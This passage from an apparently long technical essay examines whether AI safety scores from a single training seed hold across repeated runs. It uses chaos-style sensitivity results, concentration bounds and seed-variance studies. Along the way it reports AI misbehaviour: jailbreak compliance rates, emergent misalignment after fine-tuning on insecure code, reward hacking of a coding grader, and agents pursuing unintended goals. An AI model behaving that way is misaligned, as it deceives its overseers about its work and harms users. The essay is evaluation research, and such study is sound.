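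Language models were less predictable. Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned MultiBERTs checkpoints saved after 20,000, 200,000 and two million pretraining steps. On two of the five language tasks, the fully pretrained checkpoint had the highest barriers. They found the same tendency when they fine-tuned OLMo-1B, which has about a billion weights, on mathematics problems. They suspect that long pretraining can make a model brittle. An evaluator therefore cannot assume that more pretraining will make results more consistent after fine-tuning.

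### Growth without an exponential

Under the linear approximation, the distance between two runs should be proportional to the initial perturbation and could grow exponentially. But Kwok and colleagues found that the distance between the weights in their ResNet-20 runs did not grow exponentially over training, and that it followed almost the same curve for different sizes of perturbation.

The distance may have grown very rapidly at first and then levelled off at a value that depends on the training recipe, but Kwok and colleagues leave the mechanism open. *Leveraging chaotic transients in the training of artificial neural networks* (2025) did report a clear phase of exponential growth in small networks, lasting about 30 passes through the data, so the pattern seems to vary with the network and the period of training.

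The Lipschitz argument can fail even without exponential growth, because L depends on the ratio of the final change to the initial one. In one of the fine-tuning experiments, an early perturbation of relative size 0.01 left the two image networks 40.4 units apart, and a perturbation 1,000 times smaller left them 39.4 units apart. The smaller perturbation was therefore amplified nearly 1,000 times more. If this pattern continues for still smaller perturbations, no useful Lipschitz constant exists for the trained weights.

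### Comparing a perturbation with the limit

The network in the ResNet-20 experiments has about a million weights, so its initialisation is about 1,000 long in standard units. The smallest perturbations in the experiments are a Gaussian perturbation 0.01% of that size, which has a length of 0.1, and a perturbation of only one weight at the same relative scale, which has a length of 0.0001.

If L were 0.0154, a step of 0.1 could change the score by at most 0.0015, and the one-weight perturbation could change it by at most 0.0000015. We cannot tell from the barriers whether ResNet-20 met this limit, because a barrier measures the loss of networks between the two endpoints, while a safety score is measured on an endpoint itself. Two networks with a barrier between them can have the same score. Kwok and colleagues also report test accuracy, but they average it over many runs and round it to the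 nearest percentage point, which makes it too coarse for this comparison.

*Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* tested this more directly by measuring how much a final score changed. It trained a 14-layer image network twice on CIFAR-10 with every source of randomness fixed. In the second run, one initial weight differed by a single bit, the smallest change the computer's number format allows, such as from −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313.

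After three passes through the data, the accuracies of the two networks differed by more than ten percentage points. By the end of training, the gap had shrunk to about 0.12 points. Even that gap amounts to a change of 2.6 × 10⁸ percentage points per unit of initial weight, or 2.6 million per unit if accuracy is measured from 0 to 1. If the weight's standard deviation was 0.1, L for accuracy is at least 260,000 in standard units, about 17 million times the limit.

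The cross-entropy loss on the test images also changed by 1.8 × 10⁷ per unit. This loss varies smoothly with the network's outputs, whereas accuracy can jump when one prediction changes, which might exaggerate its slope.

This sensitivity was not rare. The experiment repeated the procedure 100 times, choosing a random weight each time, and the standard deviation of accuracy was 0.21 percentage points, compared with 0.26 when every source of randomness varied. In networks eight times as wide, any two runs disagreed on only 3.8% of test images, down from about 10.6%. But a one-bit change still produced as much disagreement as an entirely new seed, so widening the network did not make the score smooth in the initialisation.

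The score seems to be steep around typical initialisations, so the Poincaré inequality, which uses the average slope, does not obviously give a useful bound. Only the linear model, which had no hidden layer, was stable. A one-bit change did not alter any of its test predictions.

The same result is a problem for using McDiarmid's inequality. The 14-layer network trained for about 49,000 steps. If its batches were independent, the inequality would require each one to move the score by at most about 0.00014. A one-bit change typically moved accuracy by about 0.003 between two runs, and replacing an early batch changes the weights by much more than one bit. The limit is therefore about 20 times too small for early batches.

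This sensitivity also lasts longer into training than the loss barriers might imply. When runs were trained identically for the first 50 of 500 passes and differed randomly afterwards, their accuracy varied nearly as much as when they differed randomly from the start. Two networks in the same basin can still give different answers to individual inputs.

### Sensitivity in language-model pretraining

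Liu and colleagues ran similar experiments on a language model with 77 million weights, which they trained for 5,000 steps. They perturbed a saved checkpoint by a relative amount of about 10⁻⁵, then trained the original and the perturbed copy on the same batches.

After another 200 steps from the checkpoint at step 2,000, the two copies disagreed about the most likely next token 35.7% of the time. They gave different answers to 16.2% of benchmark questions, although the validation loss and average accuracy barely changed. Only 0.8% of the texts they wrote were identical, even though both models always chose their most likely token. An early difference changes the context for every later token, so small disagreements can build up over a response.

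Perturbing the model at step 2,000 changed its answers to 28 of 200 common-sense questions, while the same perturbation at step 4,000 changed none. All three training seeds showed this contrast. The sensitive checkpoints fell between steps 1,500 and 3,500, so this model's sensitive period was not confined to the very start of training. The learning rate predicted most of the variation in sensitivity between checkpoints, which fits the role of η in the chain rule.

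Liu and colleagues found a weaker effect when they continued training an existing checkpoint of a model with 1.5 billion weights. The copies disagreed on about 2.3% of next tokens, but about a third of their generated texts differed. The model had already finished pretraining when it was perturbed, so the result does not establish that large models are equally stable near initialisation.

Developers can reduce the amplification, but the model gets noticeably worse. When Liu and colleagues lowered the learning rate and damped the optimiser's running averages during sensitive periods, disagreement on next tokens fell from 35.7% to 0.83%, while validation loss rose by 0.11. They tested this against a tiny perturbation over 200 steps, which is a much easier problem than making models from independent seeds agree.

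The closest evidence on safety behaviour comes from Chang and colleagues, who repeated training runs from one pretraining seed. The runs differed only because of hardware and software effects. After safety training, they compared how often the models complied with each jailbreak prompt.

| What two models share | Correlation of results across prompts |
|---|---|
| The same pretraining run, with different post-training seeds | 0.985 |
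| The same pretraining seed, in separate runs | 0.844 |
| The same data only, with different pretraining seeds | 0.814 |

Sharing a seed made two runs only slightly more alike than sharing the data alone. Runs that shared only the initialisation, or only the data order, showed no detectable gain in similarity. Rounding differences during pretraining had almost as much effect on which jailbreaks worked as a new seed did. If the map from the initialisation and data order to these results were smooth enough for a useful Lipschitz bound, such small rounding differences should have had little effect.

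### Sensitive weights and stable scores

Someone who defends single-seed evaluation can accept all of this and still expect safety scores to agree across seeds, because many different sets of weights can produce equally safe networks. Two runs can end with very different weights without one being safer than the other.

In a simple model, a tiny change in the starting weights can greatly change the trained weights without changing the model's output. Liang and Montúfar (2025), in *Gradient Descent with Large Step Sizes*, studied gradient descent on the loss ½(u·v − y)², where u and v are vectors of weights and y is a fixed target. They proved that, for starting points on the edge of the region where training converges, an arbitrarily small change can send the weights to a solution of arbitrarily large size. Specifying the starting point more precisely does not make the solution predictable.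 But every one of these solutions has u·v = y, so they all get the same score on an evaluation that depends only on u·v.

Results from real networks also partly support the reply. In the one-bit experiment, pairs of networks disagreed on 10.6% of test images, but their accuracies had a standard deviation of only 0.21 percentage points. Liu and colleagues also saw many answers change while average accuracy stayed nearly the same. Some answers went from right to wrong and others from wrong to right, so the changes mostly cancelled.

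Cancellation could account for nearly all of this stability. Suppose two networks disagree on 10.6% of CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images, and each disagreement independently favours one network or the other with equal probability. The difference between their accuracies then has a standard deviation of √(0.106/10,000), or 0.33 percentage points. The corresponding standard deviation for each network's accuracy is 0.23 points, close to the measured 0.21.

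The reply is therefore correct that a score can be sensitive to small changes in the seed and still have a narrow spread, as in the earlier sine example. So diverging weights are not evidence that safety scores vary widely.

But the reply also drops the original argument. If scores agree because changes on different prompts cancel, the stability comes from averaging over prompts. Neither the number of random initial weights nor Lévy's lemma guarantees it. To expect this cancellation, we must also assume that a new seed changes the responses to different prompts more or less independently.

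That assumption is less likely to hold for jailbreaks than for photographs, because many prompts in a safety evaluation can share one attack method. Suppose an evaluation has 3,000 prompts and two runs typically get different results on 10% of them. If the changes are independent and equally likely to go either way, each run's score has a standard deviation of about 0.004. This is below 0.005, so Chebyshev's inequality would guarantee that the evaluator's requirement is met. If the prompts instead fall into 30 groups of 100, and all the results in a group change together, the standard deviation is about 0.041, which is far too large for that guarantee.

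Both cases have the same number of prompts and the same rate of disagreement between runs, and either can occur when the weights diverge completely. Running the training recipe several times and comparing the scores can distinguish them.

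## Thresholds, rare failures and outcomes that fall into two clusters

Some evaluations jump even if training is smooth. Suppose a company releases a model only if its safety score is at most 0.05, and records the verdict as 0 for a pass and 1 for a fail. If some initialisations pass and others fail, any path from a passing one to a failing one contains a point where the verdict flips. Two initialisations on either side of that point can be arbitrarily close together while their verdicts differ by 1, so the verdict has no finite Lipschitz constant.

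Concentration can still help if we apply it to the score before applying the threshold. If the score's L is at most 0.0154, at least 99% of seeds score within 0.05 of the mean. When the mean is more than 0.05 from the pass mark, all of those seeds get the same verdict. When the mean is close to the mark, seeds can get different verdicts even if their scores hardly vary. For example, if scores follow a bell curve with mean 0.055 and standard deviation 0.005, about 16% of seeds pass and 84% fail.

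Whether a model passes a test for *emergent misalignment* can depend on the seed. Emergent misalignment is the tendency of some models to give harmful answers to unrelated questions after fine-tuning on a narrow task such as writing insecure code. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code and, for comparison, on secure code, using two seeds. They counted a model as misaligned if the insecure version scored significantly worse for alignment than the secure one. The insecure version of Llama-3.1-70B scored 0.99 points worse on a ten-point scale with one seed, which was not significant, and 2.06 points worse with the other, which was. Across the 12 models, the effect was significant in two with the first seed and in five with the second.

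Pollanen (2026) likewise found in *The Viscosity of Logic* that changing only the seed could switch Mistral-7B's logic score between positive and negative, though the score came from only three test items.

### Most likely tokens and sampled answers

Language models have a similar threshold at every token. The model computes a number called a *logit* for each possible next token. Under *greedy decoding*, it outputs the token with the highest logit. If the top two logits are nearly equal, a tiny change can swap their order, and everything the model writes afterwards may be different.

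Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, ran the same weights in two 16-bit number formats, BF16 and FP16, which round numbers differently. Between 49% and 100% of prompts produced different outputs, depending on the model and benchmark. In a test of the small model TinyLlama, the median gap between the top two logits was about 0.00001 where outputs diverged and 5.9 for prompts where they agreed. With Qwen2.5-3B, changing the format switched 19% of maths answers between right and wrong. The two formats can still give similar average accuracy if the gains and losses cancel out.

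Sampling removes this jump. The model converts the logits into probabilities with a function called *softmax*, then draws a token at random from those probabilities instead of taking the top one. *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (2025) proves that the probabilities change by at most half as much as the logits. This bound applies at a *temperature* of 1, where temperature is a number that divides the logits before softmax. *On the Properties of the Softmax Function with Application in Game Theory* (2017) explains that the Lipschitz bound is inversely proportional to the temperature, so the smoothing disappears as the temperature approaches zero.

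For example, suppose that only two tokens are plausible and a change in the weights shifts the gap between their logits by 0.026, roughly the size of the rounding errors that Du and colleagues found in individual logits. At temperature 1, this shift changes each token's probability by at most 0.0065. At temperature 0.01, it can change the probability by 0.57, and under greedy decoding it can change it by 1.

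These small changes can add up over a response. If every token is a choice of this kind, the probability of an unsafe answer can change by at most 0.065 over 10 tokens at temperature 1. For 1,000 tokens the same calculation gives a bound of 6.5, which is uninformative because a probability cannot change by more than 1. Sampling therefore makes the score continuous in the trained weights, but it does not guarantee a small L for long responses.

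### Averaging over prompts

Averaging many pass-or-fail results can also smooth a score if the results change at different points in the space of initialisations. Suppose an evaluation has 1,000 prompts, and whether the model fails on prompt i depends on a single initial weight, measured in standard units.

| The model fails on prompt i when | Behaviour of the score | Standard deviation over seeds |
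|---|---|---|
| x₁ > 0, for every prompt | Jumps from 0 to 1 | 0.50 |
| x₁ > bᵢ, with the thresholds bᵢ spread evenly from −2 to 2 | Climbs in steps of 0.001 | 0.24 |
| xᵢ > 0, with a different weight for each prompt | Moves in steps of 0.001 | 0.016 |

If every prompt has the same threshold, using more prompts does not reduce the spread across seeds. Varying the thresholds turns the jump into a ramp, but the ramp's slope is 0.25, about 16 times the limit, so seeds still differ widely. The spread becomes small only when different prompts depend on different weights. McDiarmid's inequality, which allows jumps, then applies. Each weight can change the score by at most 0.001, so at most 1.4% of seeds score 0.05 or more from the mean.

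A smooth-looking score is therefore not enough; failures on different prompts must also have largely unrelated causes, unlike the jailbreaks in the earlier example, which share an attack method.

### What two clusters imply about L

Sampling and averaging affect only the evaluation. If a training recipe produces two kinds of network, one much safer than the other, even a perfectly smooth evaluation will give two groups of scores. We can work out how steep the score must be in that case without knowing how training works.

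Suppose at least a fraction p of initialisations score a or less and at least a fraction p score b or more, where a is less than b and p is less than ½. Let z = Φ⁻¹(1 − p), the value that a standard Gaussian exceeds with probability p. The low-scoring set has probability at least p = Φ(−z). By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, the initialisations within distance r of it have probability at least

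Φ(r − z).

If r is greater than 2z, this is more than Φ(z) = 1 − p, so less than a fraction p of initialisations lie further away. The high-scoring set is too large to fit among them. Some high-scoring initialisation must therefore be within r of a low-scoring one. This holds for every r above 2z, and the score differs by at least b − a between the two, so

L ≥ (b − a) / (2Φ⁻¹(1 − p)).

Suppose 30% of seeds score below 0.05 and 30% score above 0.30. Then p = 0.3, Φ⁻¹(0.7) is about 0.524, and L is at least 0.25/1.049, or 0.24. This is about 15 times the limit of 0.0154, even though up to 40% of seeds may score in between.

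The groups can also have different sizes. If at least a fraction p of seeds score a or less and at least a fraction q score b or more, the denominator becomes Φ⁻¹(1 − p) + Φ⁻¹(1 − q), provided this is positive. With 98% of seeds below 0.05 and 1% above 0.30, L is at least 0.92, about 60 times the limit. The minimum slope is steeper here because only 1% of seeds lie in the gap between 0.05 and 0.30. If no seeds lie in the gap, the score must jump and L is infinite.

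Clusters of trained weights can all have the same score, as the earlier example of relabelled networks showed. Clusters of scores are a more serious problem because they directly rule out a small L when the other random choices are fixed, as the bound assumes. If the data order determines which cluster a run joins, L with respect to the initial weights could still be small, but individual batches would then have too much influence for McDiarmid's inequality to give useful concentration.

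### Hundreds of seeds

Detecting clusters requires many training runs, which is usually practical only for small models. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on counting and addition. They used 250 seeds for counting and 200 for addition at each model size. They trained the addition models on numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers.

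The smallest models all failed this test. When Zhao and colleagues increased the depth to three layers, or the width to two attention heads per layer, the results abruptly split into a group of failures and a group with much higher accuracy. The share of successful runs then rose gradually as the models grew larger. A developer who trained one model at each size could therefore have seen either steady improvement or a sudden breakthrough, depending on the seed.

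On the counting task, over a range of widths, average accuracy fell as the models got larger because fewer runs succeeded, although the successful runs kept improving.

The clusters could have been an artefact of the scoring, since an addition answer counted as correct only if every digit was right. Zhao and colleagues therefore also measured the model's loss on the hardest token of each correct answer. This loss changes continuously with the model's probabilities, but the results still formed two clusters.

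To avoid the compute needed to train larger language models from scratch, they took Qwen2.5 models, set the weights in the final attention layer and the output layer to random values, and continued training all the weights. The training data mixed news text with questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. For the half-billion-weight model, they trained 80 reinitialisations on each data mix.

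| Share of MMLU in the data | MMLU accuracy of the 0.5-billion-weight model |
|---|---|
| 5% | Near 0% for most seeds |
| 10% | One cluster near 0%, another at 25% or above |
| More than 20% | Around 25% or above for all 80 seeds |

Guessing would give 25%, so the split at the 10% mix was mainly between models that had learned to answer in the multiple-choice format and models that had not. The split persisted when Zhao and colleagues replaced accuracy with a continuous loss, and a statistical test rejected a single-peaked distribution (p < 0.001). The training loss, however, had one smooth peak across the same 80 seeds, so a developer watching only that loss would not have seen that the models fell into two groups.

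Scores for the version with 1.5 billion weights did not split at the 10% mix, where every seed scored around 25% or above. This fits the idea that larger models learn a skill more reliably, but this model also trained for five passes through the data instead of two, so size may not be the only reason. Its scores did split at lower shares of MMLU, where Zhao and colleagues trained 20 seeds per mix. A larger model or more training may therefore move the split to rarer skills without removing it.

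The reinitialised models started with mostly identical weights, so the experiment does not show how often complete pretraining runs would split into two clusters. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined full runs of the Pythia language models, with ten seeds at each of five sizes. When the task was to continue a repeated sequence, some of the smaller models never learned the answer, but all ten seeds succeeded at both 160 million and 410 million weights.

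Even among successful runs, the skill appeared at different times. The probability of the correct token stayed very low, then rose abruptly between two checkpoints, so the jump would still have appeared if the evaluation had measured this probability instead of testing whether the correct token was the most likely one. Baherwani and colleagues recovered most of the improvement by copying attention patterns from the later checkpoint into the earlier one, which is evidence of a sudden change inside the model.

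### From capabilities to safety behaviour

The results on addition, multiple-choice answers and repeated sequences concern capabilities. Safety scores may not cluster in the same way, because that would require safety training to create similar conditions. The lower bound on L still applies to safety scores, because its proof does not depend on what the score measures.

One such condition is training data that fits more than one rule. In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues trained models to turn statements into questions, using examples that fitted both the correct grammatical rule and a simpler rule based on word order. With one data mix, most six-layer models followed the correct rule on every test sentence that distinguished the two, while some always followed the wrong one. The smaller, three-layer models instead formed a single group at around 70% accuracy.

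Refusal training can be ambiguous in the same way, because its examples might fit both "refuse harmful requests" and "refuse requests worded like these". Networks that learned different rules would behave the same on ordinary harmful requests but differently on an unusual jailbreak. A network could also learn a mixture of the two rules and get an intermediate score. For common types of request, developers can include enough examples that every seed learns to refuse, much as every Qwen seed learned the answer format with enough MMLU data. A split between seeds is more likely for rare types of request.

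Toy experiments give some direct evidence about unintended goals. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line in a maze, changing only the seed. They then offered each agent a choice between a green line and a yellow gem. Many agents pursued the line and others the gem, probably because computers represent yellow as red plus green and different agents had learned to look for different components. Some agents had no strong preference, so the groups were not cleanly separated.

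A more realistic risk is *reward hacking*, in which a model earns reward by exploiting a flaw in how its work is graded. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, trained a coding model ten times with each of eight recipes and recorded when at least half of its responses were hacks. This point varied so much between runs that the median of five runs differed from the median of the other five by 24% on average, and by 45% for one recipe. A developer who stops every run at the same step may therefore stop some before hacks reach half of responses and others after. Whether the runs' scores would form two clusters depends on how quickly hacking spreads within a run, which Deng and colleagues did not test in this way.

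### The distance to an unsafe seed

Some outcomes are too rare to show up as a second cluster in a small experiment. When Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents on another version of the maze, only one both navigated well and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. Concentration of measure implies that nearly every initialisation lies close to one that produces a rare outcome like this.

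Suppose 1% of initialisations lead to an unsafe model. Since 0.01 = Φ(−2.326), the isoperimetric inequality implies that the initialisations within distance r of an unsafe one have probability at least Φ(r − 2.326). This lower bound reaches 99% at r = 4.65. An initialisation of a billion weights has a length of about 31,600 in standard units, so 4.65 units is about 0.015% of that. Even if only one initialisation in a billion were unsafe, 99% of initialisations would be within 8.4 units of an unsafe one.

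*Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (2018) uses the same inequality to study small changes to a classifier's input. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) gives an example for images made up of 3,072 numbers. If a linear classifier makes errors on 1% of noisy copies of an image, and the noise in each number has standard deviation 0.1, then the nearest error is only 0.23 from the original image, while a typical noisy copy is 5.54 away. Ford and colleagues found that real image classifiers had errors at roughly the distances this linear model predicts.

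A typical seed can be safe even when an unsafe one is nearby. Suppose training produces an unsafe model exactly when x₁, one of the billion initial weights, is greater than 2.326. Starting from x₁ = 0, a step of 2.326 units in the x₁ direction reaches the unsafe region, but a step of 4.65 units in a random direction changes x₁ by only about 0.00015. Rounding all the initial weights to BF16 would move the initialisation by about 50 units but change x₁ by only about 0.002. Developers draw initial weights at random rather than searching for the worst direction, so their chance of getting an unsafe model is still 1%.

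The short distance does undermine the separate argument that a safe result for one seed should reassure us about similar seeds. When 1% of initialisations are unsafe, all but one or two in a trillion are within 4.65 units of a safe one, so a typical initialisation has both safe and unsafe neighbours. A safe result is informative about nearby seeds only if we can limit the slope of the score. With L = 0.0154, a model 4.65 units away can be at most 0.072 worse than the one we tested, even if it is unsafe. If the score can jump, the nearby model could be arbitrarily worse.

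An unsafe region with a flat boundary, as in the x₁ example, is also the most favourable case, because this shape keeps other initialisations as far from the region as possible. If the unsafe initialisations are scattered in many small pockets, most seeds are closer to a pocket, and small random changes are more likely to move them into it. The earlier one-bit experiments suggest that outcomes can be this finely interspersed, at least in image networks. If safety behaviour in language models is equally sensitive, a safe result for one initialisation is no better evidence about its closest neighbours than about any other seed.

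## How far safety results differ between repeated training runs

Two training runs can get the same safety score and still fail on different prompts. The score is the average probability of an unsafe response across all prompts, so it stays the same if the second model is safer than the first on one prompt and less safe on another by the same amount. Experiments with repeated training therefore need to measure both how often the models fail and which prompts they fail on.

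### Image classifiers and independent errors

For *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, Keller Jordan trained a small image network 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, changing only the seed. After 64 passes through the data, the networks averaged 94.42% accuracy on the 10,000 test images, with a standard deviation of 0.15 percentage points. The best and worst runs were 1.4 points apart, so some seeds appeared to produce noticeably better networks.

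Jordan tested whether some networks were really better than others by splitting the test images into two halves and checking whether the networks that did well on the first half also did well on the second. The top quarter of networks on the first half were only 0.02 points better than average on the second, and the best network on the first half was no better than average on the second, so their high scores on the first half were due to chance with those particular images.

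An assumption called *independent errors* explains the pattern. Let εᵢ be the fraction of seeds whose networks misclassify image i, and suppose that a network's error on one image is unrelated to its errors on the others. The variance of the error rate on n images is then

(ε₁(1 − ε₁) + … + εₙ(1 − εₙ)) / n².

One difficult image was classified correctly by 36.2% of the networks, and another by 60.7%. If the two results were independent, 22.0% of the networks would be expected to classify both correctly, and 21.8% did. For the longest training runs, the formula closely matched the measured spread in accuracy. Its numerator has n terms and its denominator is n², so the variance falls roughly in proportion to 1/n as the test set grows. Overall accuracy is stable because errors on individual images average out, as individual errors did in the one-bit experiments.

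If errors were exactly independent, every seed would have the same accuracy on an unlimited supply of similar images. To estimate how far real networks depart from this, Jordan subtracted the formula's value from the measured variance and multiplied the result by n/(n − 1). The remaining standard deviation was only 0.033 points. For networks trained for four passes, the standard deviation fell only from 0.56 to 0.52 points, so some of those seeds did produce better networks than others.

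For tasks with two classes, Jordan could predict the test-set variance by dividing a single run's error rate by 2n, where n is the number of test examples. This formula fitted 511 such tasks very closely. It relies on the networks being *calibrated* as a group, which means, for example, that among the images that 30% of networks label "cat", about 30% are cats. The formula does not apply to a refusal test, where the right response to every prompt is to refuse. If 30% of runs comply with certain prompts, calibration would require complying to be correct for about 30% of those prompts, but it is correct for none of them.

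### Where the cancellation fails

Jordan found two exceptions, the first of which was unstable fine-tuning. When Jordan fine-tuned the language model BERT-Large 1,000 times to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing, its accuracy had a standard deviation of 2.24 points. Correcting for the finite test set reduced this only to 2.08 points. For the smaller BERT-Base, the same correction reduced the standard deviation from 0.80 points to 0.21. Jordan did not try to explain why the larger model was less stable.

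The other exception was test data unlike the training data. Jordan trained 1,000 networks on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The standard deviation of their estimated accuracy across seeds was 0.034 points on similar photographs and 0.257 points on sketches of the same kinds of object, more than 50 times as much variance. Networks that did well on sketches had almost no advantage on ObjectNet, another unusual set of images, so the differences did not reflect a general ability to handle unfamiliar data.

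Jailbreaks resemble the sketches more than the ordinary photographs, because attackers look for requests that refusal training did not prepare the model for. Still, the standard deviation on the sketches is only 0.0026 on a scale from 0 to 1, about half of the 0.005 that would satisfy the evaluator in the earlier example.

Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa-large with five seeds on each of 13 tasks. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.24 percentage points across seeds, although any two models disagreed on an average of 5.2% of answers. If those disagreements were independent, the standard deviation over BoolQ's 3,270 validation questions would be 0.28 points. The average could therefore be stable simply because gains on some questions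 offset losses on others.

On one version of RTE, a task about whether one sentence follows from another, the standard deviation in accuracy across five seeds was 18 points. If the runs' disagreements were independent from one example to the next, the standard deviation over the 277 validation examples would be only 2.3 points. Average accuracy was 69.6%, and guessing gives about 50%, so some runs had probably failed to learn the task at all. Five seeds are too few to establish how often this happens.

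### Safety after fine-tuning

In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Kathleen Fraser and colleagues measured how the seed affects safety. They fine-tuned two small open models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, on versions of Dolly and Alpaca, two collections of ordinary instructions and answers, that contained no safety-related questions. They trained each combination of model and dataset with five seeds and saved a checkpoint after each of five passes through the data. They then gave every checkpoint 440 unsafe requests and measured the share it fulfilled.

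The harmfulness score varied most between seeds for Llama after four passes through Dolly, ranging from 0.73 to 0.82. Some of this variation may come from randomness in the responses, which were sampled at a temperature of 0.7. If each of the 440 responses independently had a 77% chance of being harmful, five evaluations of one unchanged model would typically span about 0.05. This probably overstates the sampling noise, because a model may answer some requests the same way nearly every time, but the seed may not account for the full 0.09 range.

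Despite this variation, fine-tuning substantially increased harmfulness for both open models on both datasets. Any one of the five seeds would have supported the conclusion that this kind of fine-tuning damages safety. However, one seed might not have been enough for a finer comparison. Raising the temperature from 0 to 0.7 made the fine-tuned Llama models more harmful on average, but the ranges overlapped so much that a researcher with one seed might have concluded the opposite.

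The direction of the effect also depends on how the model is trained. When Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service, the model became less harmful. They suggest that OpenAI had built extra safeguards into the process.

### Emergent misalignment under two seeds

In the insecure-code experiments described earlier, Schreiber and Goldstein found that five of 12 open models showed significant emergent misalignment with at least one seed. For each of these five, the table shows how much worse the insecure version scored than the secure one. Stars mark significant gaps.

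| Model | Gap with the first seed | Gap with the second seed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 3.06* | 4.42* |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.02* | 1.21* |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.99 | 2.06* |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 1.34 | 2.29* |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 0.34 | 1.00* |

Llama's gap of 0.99 was not significant, but Qwen3-235B's gap of 1.02 was. The significance test checks whether each gap differs from zero and does not compare gaps between seeds, so a model that passes with one seed and fails with the other may have a nearly identical gap in both. Larger changes, such as Llama's increase from 0.99 to 2.06, are more suggestive of a real difference between seeds, but two seeds per model give only a rough idea of the spread.

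The seed also affected when misalignment became significant. Schreiber and Goldstein looked for the last checkpoint before this happened, since a developer could stop training there. For Qwen3-235B, that checkpoint was step 24 of 40 with one seed and step 12 with the other, so a stopping point chosen from the first run would have been too late for the second.

The difference between seeds was even larger for truthfulness. With one seed, Llama-3.1-70B had learned 93% of the coding task at the last checkpoint before its truthfulness fell significantly, but with the other it had learned none. Early stopping would have worked well for the first seed and been useless for the second, although the training recipe was the same.

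The seed can matter less when fine-tuning has a strong enough effect. When Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 models on reckless medical advice instead of insecure code, all of them became significantly misaligned. The medical data was much closer to the evaluation's questions about harm and safety, which probably explains the consistent effect.

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on the same risky financial advice using several schedules for raising and lowering the learning rate. They hoped to find a run that fitted the training data at least as well as another but was much better aligned on unrelated questions.

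On a sample of 24 questions about harmful behaviour, the best run appeared to be ahead by about 15 points out of 100. On all 320 questions, the largest advantage fell to about 2 points, so the apparent difference came mostly from using too few questions. Across the runs, alignment scores closely followed the training loss, with a correlation of 0.84 for one of the scores on the full set.

This is only indirect evidence about seeds, because the learning-rate schedule is part of the training recipe. The experiment also covered only one model and one dataset. But the result supports the earlier suggestion that an average safety score can be similar across runs when it depends closely on the loss.

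### Repeating the pretraining run

Each of these fine-tuning experiments started from a fixed pretrained checkpoint, so none could measure differences between pretraining runs. Chang and colleagues designed their study to measure those differences, and they know of no earlier study that repeated pretraining on the same data and then compared which jailbreaks worked.

The study started with DataDecide, a public collection of language models that includes repeated pretraining runs on 25 datasets. For each dataset, it used three models with a billion weights each that differed only in pretraining seed. Every model then went through the same safety training twice, once with each of two post-training seeds, producing 25 × 3 × 2 = 150 models. The architecture and training settings were the same throughout, so each dataset defines one recipe.

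Each model answered each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times, at a temperature of 1. WildGuard, an automatic judge, labelled each response as a refusal or not. The share of non-refusals estimates pᵢ for that model and prompt, and the list of these shares across all prompts is the model's *vulnerability profile*.

Chang and colleagues compared two models by calculating the correlation between the models' profiles. Twenty responses give only a noisy estimate of pᵢ, so even two identical models would have a correlation below 1. The usual correction divides the measured correlation by √(ρₐρ_b), where ρₐ and ρ_b are the correlations each model would have with a repeated measurement of itself. In one group, for example, models from the same pretraining run had a measured correlation of 0.930. Each model's correlation with a repeated measurement of itself was about 0.945, so the corrected value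 is about 0.98.

The correlation between two models' results doesn't measure the difference in their overall failure rates. If one model is 10 percentage points more likely than the other to comply with every prompt, their correlation is still 1. Chang and colleagues therefore analysed the overall failure rate separately.

### How often the models failed

The dataset accounted for 49% of the variance in the overall failure rate, the pretraining run for 32%, and the post-training seed for 19%. These shares are uncertain (the 95% interval for the dataset is 12% to 70%), but they suggest that the pretraining run and post-training seed together mattered about as much as the dataset.

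A single model's failure rate typically differed from the average for its recipe by 3.44 percentage points. Combining this figure with the variance shares gives a standard deviation of about 2.7 points between pretraining runs and 2.1 points between post-training seeds. Repeating only the post-training would therefore miss the larger part of the variation.

If the scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3.44 points, about 15% of models score more than 5 points from their recipe's mean, whereas the evaluator in the earlier example wanted at most 1%. The average score is stable enough to distinguish a model that fails half the time from one that rarely fails, but not to distinguish models whose scores differ by a few points.

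Chang and colleagues tested such comparisons by taking one model from each of two recipes and checking whether the two models ranked in the same order as their recipes' six-model averages. The order was wrong in 23.4% of cases. This is close to the expected rate, because the recipes' averages had a standard deviation of 3.5 points, nearly the same as the 3.44 points of noise in a single model. When the true differences and the noise are equally large and both follow bell curves, a comparison gets the order wrong exactly a quarter of the time.

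Independent errors cannot produce a standard deviation of 3.44 points. Each probability pᵢ can have a standard deviation of at most 0.5 across runs, so the average of 3,212 independent ones can have a standard deviation of at most 0.5/√3212, or 0.88 points. The measured variance is about 15 times the variance at that limit, so at least 93% of it must come from changes that many prompts share. Some runs produce models that comply more often in general, and adding more prompts of the same kind would not average this out.

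Most of the variation across seeds in the image networks trained to convergence came from the limited number of test images, but most of the variation in these language models' safety scores reflects real differences between the models, or at least in how the judge rated them.

### Which prompts they failed on

The pattern of failures depended on different things from the overall rate.

| What two models share | Average correlation between vulnerability profiles |
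|---|---|
| The pretraining run | 0.984 |
| The recipe, but not the pretraining run | 0.811 |
| Neither | 0.779 |

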